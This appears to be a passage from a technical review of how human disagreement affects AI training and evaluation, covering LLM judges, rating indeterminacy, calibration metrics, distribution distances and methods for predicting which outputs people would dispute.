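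*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that drops answers when two AI judges disagree too much about them. For each prompt, a language model writes eight answers, and both judges rate every answer against a rubric. Training then reinforces answers that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If the judges' ratings of an answer are too far apart, the method replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers, so the answer has no effect on the update.

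On medical questions, the limit was 1.2 points on a five-point scale, which excluded about 5% of answers. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, with more weight given to the more confident judge. The trained model scored 0.330 on the HealthBench benchmark with all answers included. Dropping the excluded answers raised its score to 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best model trained with a single judge. On science questions, dropping about 24% of answers raised the score from 0.372 to 0.412, but the best single-judge model scored 0.406, and the difference was not statistically significant.

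The benefit of dropping answers that judges disagreed on depended heavily on the share dropped. In a test on 1,000 medical prompts with a different pair of judges, the score was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% dropped and 0.251 with 14% dropped. There is no obvious reason why removing the 2% of answers with the strongest disagreement would lower the score when removing 5% raises it. Random differences between training runs may explain part of this, so the medical result needs repeated runs before developers rely on it.

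Even if the gain holds up, it does not show that developers should drop answers that divide people. Two AI judges can disagree because one made a mistake, in which case the reward is unreliable and the answer may be worth ignoring. But when people disagree because they want different things, their votes can all accurately reflect what they want.

### What training loses without contested cases

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of handling human disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts, with about three raters per response. They then trained seven language models on five versions of the toxicity data and measured how much the toxicity of the models' outputs fell.

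| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rating only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous responses worked worst, partly because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so this rule discarded most of the data. Averaging is a better comparison for majority voting, because both reduce a response's ratings to one label. Averaging did better than majority voting, which suggests that the dissenting ratings contained useful information. But the majority-voting version may also have had less data if many responses had no majority rating.

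An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the outputs. Ali and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Their results show that disputed ratings can help reduce toxicity as this judge measures it, but they don't show whether the raters who dissented would be happier with the resulting models.

Average scores can also hide the loss of rare but important cases. Liu and colleagues warn that their rule could exclude an answer because one judge correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed. Likewise, if only one of three physicians notices a dangerous drug interaction, their disagreement is a reason to check the answer. Dropping the answer removes an example that the model needs.

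A reward model will still score answers similar to those in a disputed pair, even if the developer drops that pair from the training data. For example, if a developer drops the MultiPref pairs in which raters disagreed over how to refuse, the reward model will score refusals by generalising from pairs on which raters agreed, and the developer will have a policy on refusals without anyone having chosen it.

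Dropping also discards the evidence a developer needs to predict disagreement on new outputs. Zhang and colleagues could train their distributional models on HelpSteer2 only because its creators had kept the individual ratings.

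## How to test a judge when people do not agree on the right rating

The standard way to test a judge is to count how often it matches a single gold label for each output. When more than one rating is defensible, that label depends partly on which one the raters happened to choose, so the test may favour a worse judge.

### Treating the judge as one more rater

Because people rarely agree perfectly, developers often compare how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, treats human–human agreement as the ceiling for the judge. The judge's kappas with two annotators were 0.76 and 0.71 for completeness, which was within the human range. They were between 0.57 and 0.63 for conciseness and faithfulness, below that range.

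*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, reports a kappa of 0.63 between the judge and people, compared with 0.56 between people. It concludes that the judge was statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. But the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before giving their own ratings, which may have drawn them towards its verdicts.

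The Alternative Annotator Test is a more formal version. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes it as checking whether a model aligns with a group of annotators at least as well as a held-out member does. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used it with three graduate students who each labelled 50 items. The test leaves out one student at a time and compares how well the judge and that student align with the other two, with an allowance of 0.15 in the judge's favour. On one task the judge averaged 0.89 and the students 0.81. The judge passed by beating two of the three students, as it needed to beat only half of them.

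All these comparisons become easier to pass as people disagree more. In Alnasser and colleagues' study of how chatbots reply to challenges, the judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52 and the two experts' kappa with each other was 0.54, so the judge looked about as good as a second expert. But the judge matched fewer than half of the labels on which both experts agreed. The judge's kappa comes from a larger sample, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a reader could not tell from the kappas alone that the judge missed so many of the agreed labels.

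### When a rater can defend two answers

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the question raters answer. Most rating tasks use forced choice, meaning a rater must pick one option even if several seem correct. "Rating indeterminacy" is the paper's term for cases where the instructions don't single out one correct option, for instance because context is missing or the criterion is vague.

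Their alternative is to let each rater mark every option that could reasonably apply. The marked options are the rater's response set. For a question about toxicity, the possible response sets are "toxic", "not toxic" and both.

Forced choice hides how many raters would have accepted the other answer. Let $p$ be the share of raters who pick "toxic" when they must choose, and let $\beta$ be the probability that a rater who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The share of raters whose response sets include "toxic" is

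$$p + \beta(1-p).$$

If three of ten raters pick "toxic", this share could be anywhere from 30% (if $\beta$ is 0) to 100% (if $\beta$ is 1). Collecting more forced choices improves the estimate of $p$ but does not help estimate $\beta$. Soft labels do not help either, because they record only the forced choices.

Suppose three of ten raters accept only "toxic", three accept only "not toxic", and four accept both but pick "not toxic" when they must choose one. Guerdan and colleagues describe four ways to aggregate such ratings.

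| Ratings collected | Method | Result for this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Take the majority | "Not toxic" |
| Forced choice | Keep the shares (soft label) | Toxic 30%, not toxic 70% |
| Response sets | Keep options that at least half the raters marked | Both options |
| Response sets | Keep the share who marked each option | Toxic 70%, not toxic 70% |

The shares in the last row add up to more than 100% because raters can mark both options. Guerdan and colleagues recommend using the mean squared difference to compare these shares with the judge's.

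### How two judges can swap rank

Suppose a developer has 100 comments. Eighty are clear, and judges A and B each label 76 of them correctly. The other 20 divide raters in the way just described. Judge A labels all 20 "not toxic" and judge B labels all 20 "toxic". The developer wants to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
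| Matches the majority label | 96% | 76% |
| Makes the removal decision the developer wants | 76% | 96% |

The standard test picks judge A, which would leave up 20 comments that the developer wants to remove. This result depends on the developer's cut-off, which Guerdan and colleagues call $\tau$. If the developer removes a comment only when 80% of raters could call it toxic, the 20 comments should stay up and judge A is better. With response sets, the developer can see what each cut-off would do, but still has to decide which one is right. With forced choice, the raters in effect set the cut-off instead of the developer, by giving doubtful comments the benefit of the doubt.

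### How much the choice of ratings matters

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity and factual consistency. For each measure of agreement, they selected the judge that scored best, then checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected through forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected through response sets. In an example published with the paper's code, the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

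One reason is that judges resolve doubtful cases differently. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, estimates of $\beta$ ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. If raters varied as much, three "fluent" votes out of ten could mean that either 37% or 67% of them would accept "fluent". A developer with a cut-off of 50% would make opposite decisions at these two values.

The evidence is limited because the datasets contained no human response sets. Guerdan and colleagues calculated these sets using different values of $\beta$ from the range they had estimated for the judges, and kept $\beta$ the same for every item in a task. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how far forced choice can mislead a developer if people resolve doubt in these ways. The study did not measure how often people do so. When $\beta$ was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best comparison of soft labels selected judges that were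 nearly as good.

A developer can reduce the problem before collecting response sets by adding a "tie" or "maybe" option to the rating instructions and defining when to use it. In a simulation with 50 judges, one rating per item under fully specified instructions was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item under vague ones. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice ratings and response sets on about 100 items, then use them to estimate the response sets for the rest.

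One objection is that raters might mark every option to save effort. Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty. They also found that random rater error did little to change the ranking of judges, because it affects the human ratings in every comparison equally. This second point is less convincing for an absolute score, since careless marking would make many outputs look more open to interpretation than they are.

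### Splitting results by human agreement

A developer can run a simpler check on existing ratings if several people rated each output. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's results separately for outputs that people agree on and outputs that they don't. They examined the sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, as well as 1,600 summaries that three experts had each rated from 1 to 5. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the summaries' coherence ratings, with Mistral Large 2 as the judge.

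| Summaries | Share of all summaries | Between experts | Judge and median expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| All three experts agreed | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Under 60% of ratings matched the median | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the judge appears to agree with the experts nearly as much as they agree with each other. In the second row, agreement is much weaker where the experts had no doubts. The selection guarantees the experts' 1.00, so it is more useful to compare the judge's own figures, 0.35 and 0.55.

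The judge's use of the scale probably explains much of this difference. It never rated a summary 1 and almost never rated one 5, although more than 24% of summaries had a median expert rating of 5. People tend to agree most at the ends of a scale, which this judge avoided. Changing the prompt might correct this, but a developer who saw only the overall alpha of 0.49 would have no reason to try it.

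Averages can hide even larger mismatches. In 14 comparisons between answers from two older models, the human raters agreed unanimously on each verdict. Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as the judge, preferred the second model in 64% of these comparisons, exactly as often as people did, but it matched their verdict in only six. Fourteen comparisons are too few to measure the judge's accuracy, but they show that a judge can give a model the same win rate as people do and still get many verdicts wrong.

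How well a judge appears to perform also depends on the statistic. For one judge's ratings of relevance, alpha was 0.25, which would normally count as a failure. A rank correlation on the same data was 0.53, which would count as moderate. Elangovan and colleagues accept that a single human label per output can be enough when there is little ambiguity, or when people overwhelmingly prefer one of two models.

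### Why a perfect predictor can look badly calibrated

Some judges report a confidence with each verdict. They are calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that 90% of the verdicts with 90% confidence are correct. The usual test groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

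where $B_m$ is one bin, $N$ is the number of verdicts and ECE stands for expected calibration error.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this test fails when "correct" means matching the majority. If 60 of 100 people chose an answer, a classifier that knows exactly how people voted would give that answer a probability of 60%. Its top answer always matches the majority, so the test compares 60% with an accuracy of 100% and records an error of 40 percentage points.

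Baan and colleagues confirmed this on the ChaosNLI items from SNLI. The perfect predictor had an ECE of 0.25, which means the average majority was 75%. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the confidence of all predictions with a single setting, cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. But the average distance between RoBERTa's predictions and the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction reduced the number of both very poor and nearly perfect predictions.

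The argument is mathematical, so it applies equally to current judges. ECE is still useful for some purposes, because a judge's confidence can refer to two different probabilities. If 60 of 100 people choose an answer, the chance that the next person will choose it is about 60%, but the chance that most of the pool favours it is close to 100%. A developer who only needs the majority verdict can reasonably use ECE to test the second probability. Finding contested outputs requires the first, because a judge that reports 99% on a 60–40 split hides the disagreement.

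### Distances between two distributions

To test whether a judge predicts the human split, a developer needs to measure the distance between the human shares $p_i$ and the judge's shares $q_i$. The simplest measure is the Manhattan distance, $\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$, which ranges from 0 to 2. Baan and colleagues use half of this, the total variation distance.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m_i = (p_i+q_i)/2$:

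$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when a judge gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Some papers report its square root, so readers need to check which version a figure refers to.

The Wasserstein distance suits rating scales because it depends on how far apart the ratings are. It is the smallest total movement of ratings that turns one distribution into the other. For example, moving 20% of the ratings by one point adds 0.2 to the distance. On a scale with equal steps, it equals $\sum_k |P_k-Q_k|$, where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of ratings at or below $k$ in the two distributions.

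Suppose 70% of people rate an answer 4 out of 5 and 30% rate it 5.

| Judge's prediction | Manhattan | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% rate it 4, 10% rate it 5 | 0.40 | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| 50% rate it 4, 50% rate it 5 | 0.40 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| 20% rate it 1, 70% rate it 4, 10% rate it 5 | 0.40 | 0.138 | 0.80 |

The Manhattan distance is the same for all three predictions. Jensen–Shannon divergence is higher for the first than for the second because the first underestimates the less common rating. It is highest for the third because the judge predicted 1s and nobody gave a 1. It would be the same if the judge had predicted 3s in place of the 1s, whereas the Wasserstein distance would fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

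### The limit set by a small number of raters

We should not expect a judge to reach a distance of zero, because the observed human shares contain sampling noise. Suppose a pool of raters splits 70–30 and a judge predicts that split exactly. The judge's average Manhattan distance from the observed shares would still be 0.41 with three raters drawn from the pool, 0.22 with ten and 0.07 with a hundred. This limit on measurable performance is called the noise ceiling.

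With few raters, the Manhattan distance can give an overconfident judge a better score than an accurate one. Suppose the pool splits 90–10 and three people vote. A judge that predicts the 90–10 split has an average distance of 0.29 from the votes, while one that predicts everyone will choose the majority answer has an average distance of 0.20. The overconfident prediction is exactly right 73% of the time, because all three raters choose the majority answer that often. With a hundred raters, the average distance is about 0.05 for the accurate judge and still 0.20 for the overconfident one. Mean squared error avoids this problem because, with any number of raters, its expected value is lowest when the judge predicts the pool's true shares.

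Baan and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item and using their shares to predict the shares among all 100. Two sets of predictions made this way had errors of almost the same size and frequency, while RoBERTa's errors were often much larger, with or without temperature scaling. The ceiling is slightly too demanding because the 20 votes were among the 100 being predicted, and votes from 20 new people would have given less accurate predictions.

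Most datasets have too few raters to do this for each output. Elangovan and colleagues suggest grouping outputs by their majority answer or median human rating, then pooling the human ratings and the judge's ratings separately within each group. They then average the Jensen–Shannon divergence across groups, giving larger groups more weight. Pooling reduces the noise but lets errors on different outputs cancel out. If people are divided over one output in a group and agree on another, a judge that reverses the two could still score perfectly. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results by level of human agreement.

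### Ratings that have a right answer

Matching the human distribution is a poor goal when the raters are mistaken. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes between reproducing a distribution of human labels and recovering a true label from noisy annotations. For fact-checking, only the true label matters. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater was right more often than the human majority. A judge that perfectly predicted the majority would therefore be less accurate than the AI rater, and any measure of distance from the human votes would give it credit for repeating people's mistakes.

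An official answer is not always right, though. Some grammar benchmarks contain pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, and label one sentence in each pair acceptable. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* cites research in which language models matched the intended labels better than people did. The researchers argued that the human "errors" often reflected real variation in what speakers accept. If a benchmark's builders replace human checkers with a model that follows the intended labels, they will miss the pairs whose labels speakers reject.

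How a developer should test a judge depends on whether something other than the raters' opinions can settle the rating, such as a calculation, a source document or a program that either runs or fails. One output may need both kinds of test. For a medical answer, the developer can check the judge's verdict on the dose against a reference and compare its rating of the tone with response sets from patients. If both go into a single helpfulness score, a judge could make up for wrong verdicts on doses by predicting which tone people like.

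## How to predict disagreement on outputs nobody has rated

Most outputs have no human ratings, so a developer who wants reviewers to check the outputs people would disagree about usually has to predict which those are. The developer can train a model to do this on outputs that several people have rated. Without such ratings, the developer has to rely on models that weren't trained for the task, either by asking them how people would rate an output or by looking for signs of uncertainty, such as conflicting answers.

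### Training on vote shares

A model can learn to predict split votes if its training target is the soft label and not the majority answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which compares the human share $p_i$ for each answer with the model's predicted share $q_i$:

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i + \sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The term $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ is the entropy of the human votes, which the model cannot change. The remaining term is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the prediction matches the votes. Minimising cross-entropy therefore also minimises KL divergence. If raters split 70–30, a prediction of 70% gives a cross-entropy of 0.61 and a KL divergence of zero. A prediction of 99% raises these to 1.39 and 0.78.

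Three votes provide little information about one output, but they can still be useful for training. By chance, the observed share will be too high on some outputs and too low on others, and these errors tend to cancel over thousands of similar outputs. However, a large model can memorise the errors, especially if the training set is small.

An early test of this approach used images. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues built a dataset called CIFAR-10H by collecting 511,400 judgments on 10,000 small, blurry photographs, about 51 per photograph. People chose among ten categories, such as cat, dog and deer. Peterson and colleagues then trained eight types of image classifier on the share of votes each category received and, for comparison, on a single label per image.

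Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on new images of the same kind, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar ones, such as an ibex that the classifier should call a deer. The classifiers also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Methods that softened the labels without human votes matched human uncertainty less well.

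Researchers have found similar benefits with text. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) cites a 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues as part of the evidence that training on disagreement generally works at least as well as training on a single label. But most of this work aimed to build better classifiers, and a classifier can become more accurate without becoming good at finding the items people disagree about.

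### Predicting each person's answer

A model can also learn how particular annotators respond and then combine its predictions for all of them. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran argue that majority voting can make training labels inconsistent. If different people rate two similar sentences, the majority may call one hate speech and the other acceptable. Their model predicts each annotator's label separately, which preserves the consistency of that person's choices. It matched or beat the baseline models on seven subjective tasks, and on all seven its measure of uncertainty correlated more closely with real disagreement than standard measures did.

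Training a separate model for every annotator takes a lot of resources. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one model per group. It reports better classification with this method than with majority labels or individual annotator models.

A series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi, tests such methods on shared data. The second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used only subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which had four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another. In one item, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5.

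Teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's label, or both. Earlier editions scored predicted distributions by cross-entropy, but the organisers switched to Manhattan and Wasserstein distances after research found that cross-entropy gave counterintuitive results. One problem, visible in the formula above, is that a perfect prediction gets a worse score on a divided item than on a unanimous one, because the score includes the entropy of the votes.

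Fifteen teams submitted predictions. Two of them prompted a language model with examples of an annotator's past labels, predicted that person's answer to the new item, and added up the predictions to get a distribution. One of these teams had first trained its model on more than 40 datasets with high disagreement. Another team added the annotators' personal details and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most. A team that generated several answers got reliable gains from averaging them or taking a vote. Picking the best answer, which works in mathematics, did not give reliable gains. Large models were not always necessary, since the team that came first in predicting the distribution of irony labels used XLM-R, a much older and smaller multilingual model.

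Predicting each rater's answer would let a developer estimate how a different mix of raters would vote, as long as the training data includes people like them. But it requires a record of who gave each rating, which the public version of HelpSteer2 lacks.

### Judges fitted to human ratings

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, applied soft-label training to language-model judges. They trained a judge to give each rating a probability matching the share of human raters who chose it. The loss was a weighted sum of KL divergence and cross-entropy on the majority label, and it worked best with about 80% of the weight on KL divergence. To discourage memorisation, they also shifted the human shares slightly during training, in whichever direction made the judge's current prediction fit them worst.

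The table shows their results for Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the human shares, followed by how often the judge's top answer matched the majority.

| Test data | No training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 2.08, 83.1% | 0.72, 92.6% | 0.31, 93.0% |
| MNLI (inference) | 1.77, 83.5% | 0.74, 89.2% | 0.23, 89.0% |
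| SummEval (summaries) | 4.94, 22.7% | 0.74, 45.8% | 0.52, 46.6% |
| MT-Bench (chat answers) | 3.36, 62.0% | 0.83, 63.0% | 0.68, 63.6% |

Training on vote shares made the predicted distributions more accurate and hardly reduced majority accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the KL term. Removing it raised the divergence on MNLI from 0.23 to 0.78, whereas removing the shifted shares raised it only to 0.25. The gain over majority labels was smallest on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to what most judges do. Some MT-Bench comparisons have only one human vote, so they contain no disagreement to learn from. Chen and colleagues say a main limitation of their method is that data with several ratings per item is scarce.

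Retraining the whole judge may be unnecessary. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) leave the judge's weights unchanged and correct its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For each output, a small trained component computes a correction from the activations at one layer and the judge's initial rating probabilities. The remaining layers then process the corrected activations and produce a new probability for each rating.

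Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 sets of human ratings. They measured distance from the human distributions as the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.83 in their version. The correction reduced Qwen2.5's average distance from 0.565 to 0.352. Their version of Chen and colleagues' training method did slightly better, at 0.338, but adjusted about 10 million parameters, compared with 115,000 for the correction.

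A much simpler method, which adjusts only the judge's final probabilities and uses no other information about the output, came close to both. It reached 0.377, achieving 88% of the internal correction's improvement. Such an adjustment can reduce the average distance just by making an overconfident judge less confident about everything, which would not help a developer decide which outputs to review. A low average distance is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find contested outputs.

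In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a label, a short explanation and a confidence score, and rewarded them when the confidence was close to the share of people who chose that label. Without this training, a Qwen-3 model's predicted shares for offensive posts were off by an average of 27 percentage points and correlated with the real shares at 0.58. Training on other offensive posts reduced the error to 16 points and raised the correlation to 0.75. Training on sarcasm data instead reduced the error to 23 points but lowered the correlation to 0.53, which means the predictions were closer on average but tracked the differences between posts less well.

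This weak transfer is a serious problem because developers are most likely to need predictions for new tasks that nobody has rated. Lyu and colleagues also found limited transfer between datasets, and their correction needs human ratings for each criterion the judge applies.

### Asking a model how people would vote

A developer with no suitable training data can ask a language model what share of people would choose each answer. The developer can also have the model label the output several times and treat its answers as votes.

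Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared these methods on hate speech, emotions in online comments, and the helpfulness of chatbot answers from HelpSteer2. In 95% of 120 comparisons, asking for a share tracked the variance of human labels better than sampling ten answers. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

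This result arose partly because Ni and colleagues, when sampling, asked the model for the *most likely* human label. A perfect model would give the majority answer all ten times, whether the vote was 60–40 or 100–0, so its answers would never show disagreement.

Repeated sampling also predicted disagreement poorly in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Four language models each labelled the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, at several levels of randomness. The entropy of their answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of human labels, while a small RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.47. Each comment had only three to five human annotators, and the resulting noise lowered all these correlations, but it does not explain why the trained model's correlation was about twice as high.

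Even the better method, asking for a share, predicted disagreement poorly on chatbot answers. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, the highest correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.46 for hate speech but 0.23 for the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2. Small models trained on human vote shares reached 0.55 for hate speech and almost zero for HelpSteer2. The distributional reward models discussed earlier also did poorly on HelpSteer2. Disagreement about hate speech may be easier to predict because it often depends on particular words, while people can disagree about a chatbot's answer for many reasons.

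Ni and colleagues also examined whether reasoning helps. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Developers had trained the R1 models mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. On heavily disputed items, where between a third and half of annotators disagreed with the majority, the R1 models predicted the vote more accurately than the chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped. Asking the chat models to think step by step did help, so reasoning itself was probably not the problem.

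The researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the labelling guidelines and predicted as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took into account differences in people's backgrounds. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer leads a model to treat other questions as if they had one too. The models are from early 2025, and current reasoning models may behave differently.

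The harm was also limited to the disputed items. On random samples, R1 and chat models tracked human variance about equally well. Results on disputed items alone can be misleading because they favour a model that predicts a close vote for everything, even though such a model cannot distinguish disputed items from others. Always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 17 percentage points on the disputed items. Without examples, the average errors there were 19 to 24 points for chat models that reasoned step by step and 22 to 26 points for R1 models.

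Larger models also solved only part of the problem. Across models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, majority predictions improved with size in 87% of the settings and variance predictions in 73%. On the disputed items, predictions improved in only 57%.

### Disagreement among different models

Models might disagree with each other on the same outputs that people disagree on. In the political science tasks described earlier, 13 language models disagreed more on texts that divided the human coders. A study of image classifiers offers less support for this idea.

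In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight classifiers with human votes on the CIFAR-10H photographs and on FER+, a set of faces that people had labelled by emotion. Unlike Peterson and colleagues, they trained the classifiers on a single label per image. All eight classifiers agreed with each other on 93% of the photographs that people labelled unanimously, but also on 78% of the rest. People disagreed while the classifiers all agreed on half of all the photographs and a third of the faces.

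A single classifier's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.35 on the photographs and 0.41 to 0.55 on the faces. Disagreement among all eight classifiers was little or no better as a predictor. Discarding uncertain cases still left many images that divided people, because average confidence on those images was above 95%.

These results look worse than they are because Singh and Pakrashi counted a photograph as a disagreement if even one of its 51 people dissented. If each person clicked the wrong button 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear photographs would count as disagreements. The correlations avoid this problem because they take the size of the split into account.

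A developer who missed these images would have missed few errors. Of the 5,044 photographs that divided only people, just eight were misclassified by most of the classifiers. For faces that divided only people, the error rate was about 9%, compared with 36% for faces that divided both people and classifiers. Disagreement among models therefore helped to find the models' errors, even though it predicted human disagreement poorly. A developer who mainly wants to find errors might do better to use model disagreement directly.

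In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with language-model judges. Five judges and three people rated 1,182 AI answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation for pairs of judges, pairs of people, and pairs of one judge and one person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
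|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On language quality and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The judges apparently shared standards or blind spots that people did not have. The gap was smaller for the task's requirements, which raters could check. Agreement among judges is a poor reason to assume that people would agree with their verdict, particularly when nobody can check the answer.

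Adding more judges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mukherjee and colleagues correlated the judges' average rating with the average of two people's ratings, and used a third person's ratings as a benchmark. For language quality, the correlation was about 0.25 for one judge and would approach 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges, compared with 0.43 for the third person. For hallucinations, an unlimited panel would also fall just short of the third person. These calculations concern average ratings, and a panel could predict those well but still disagree on different outputs than people do.

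### One model with five perspectives

Wawer and Chudziak gave one model several points of view instead of using different models. They prompted GPT-5.4-Nano to act as five content moderators, each with a different focus: preventing harm, understanding context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each moderator decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. They tested this on 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset that records every annotator's rating.

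Wawer and Chudziak thought the explanations might contain information missing from the votes. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the average similarity of the five explanations. They sorted the posts into four states, according to whether at least four moderators agreed and whether their explanations were similar. The table shows human disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

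| State | Moderators' votes | Explanations | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | 5–0 or 4–1 | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | 5–0 or 4–1 | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | 3–2 | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | 3–2 | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

In convergent disagreement, the moderators mention the same features of a post but draw different conclusions. Wawer and Chudziak suggest this may indicate a conflict of values and recommend these posts for human review. In divergent disagreement, the moderators may have understood the post differently, perhaps because context is missing. Convergent agreement is supposed to be the safest state for automatic decisions. In divergent agreement, the moderators reach the same decision through different arguments.

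One post in the convergent disagreement group complained that certain people had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The moderators focused on harm and community norms wanted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law wanted to keep it. Human annotators were sharply divided too, with a score of 0.82. But the post did not say who "these people" were, so the annotators may have disagreed because they imagined different targets. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish disagreement caused by different priorities from disagreement caused by different readings of the post.

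They then tested how well several signals could pick out the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One moderator's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Consistency of ten answers from one moderator | 0.64 |
| Entropy of the five votes | 0.66 |
| Entropy of ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.67 |
| Difference between the five explanations | 0.68 |
| The four states | 0.72 |
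| Classifier trained on 200 posts with human ratings | 0.73 |

The four states predicted disagreement better than every other signal that needed no training on human ratings, although the researchers used human ratings on another 200 posts to set the cut-off for counting explanations as similar. The advantage came from the different perspectives. With five identical prompts, the method did no better than measuring how much the explanations differed. Results were similar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3.

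If reviewers checked the 25% of posts with the highest scores, they would find about 46% of the most disputed posts at an AUROC of 0.72, 40% at 0.66 and 35% at 0.61, compared with 25% if they chose posts at random. These estimates are for scores that follow bell curves of equal width, one for the most disputed posts and one for the rest. The method is useful, but it would still miss more than half of the most disputed posts.

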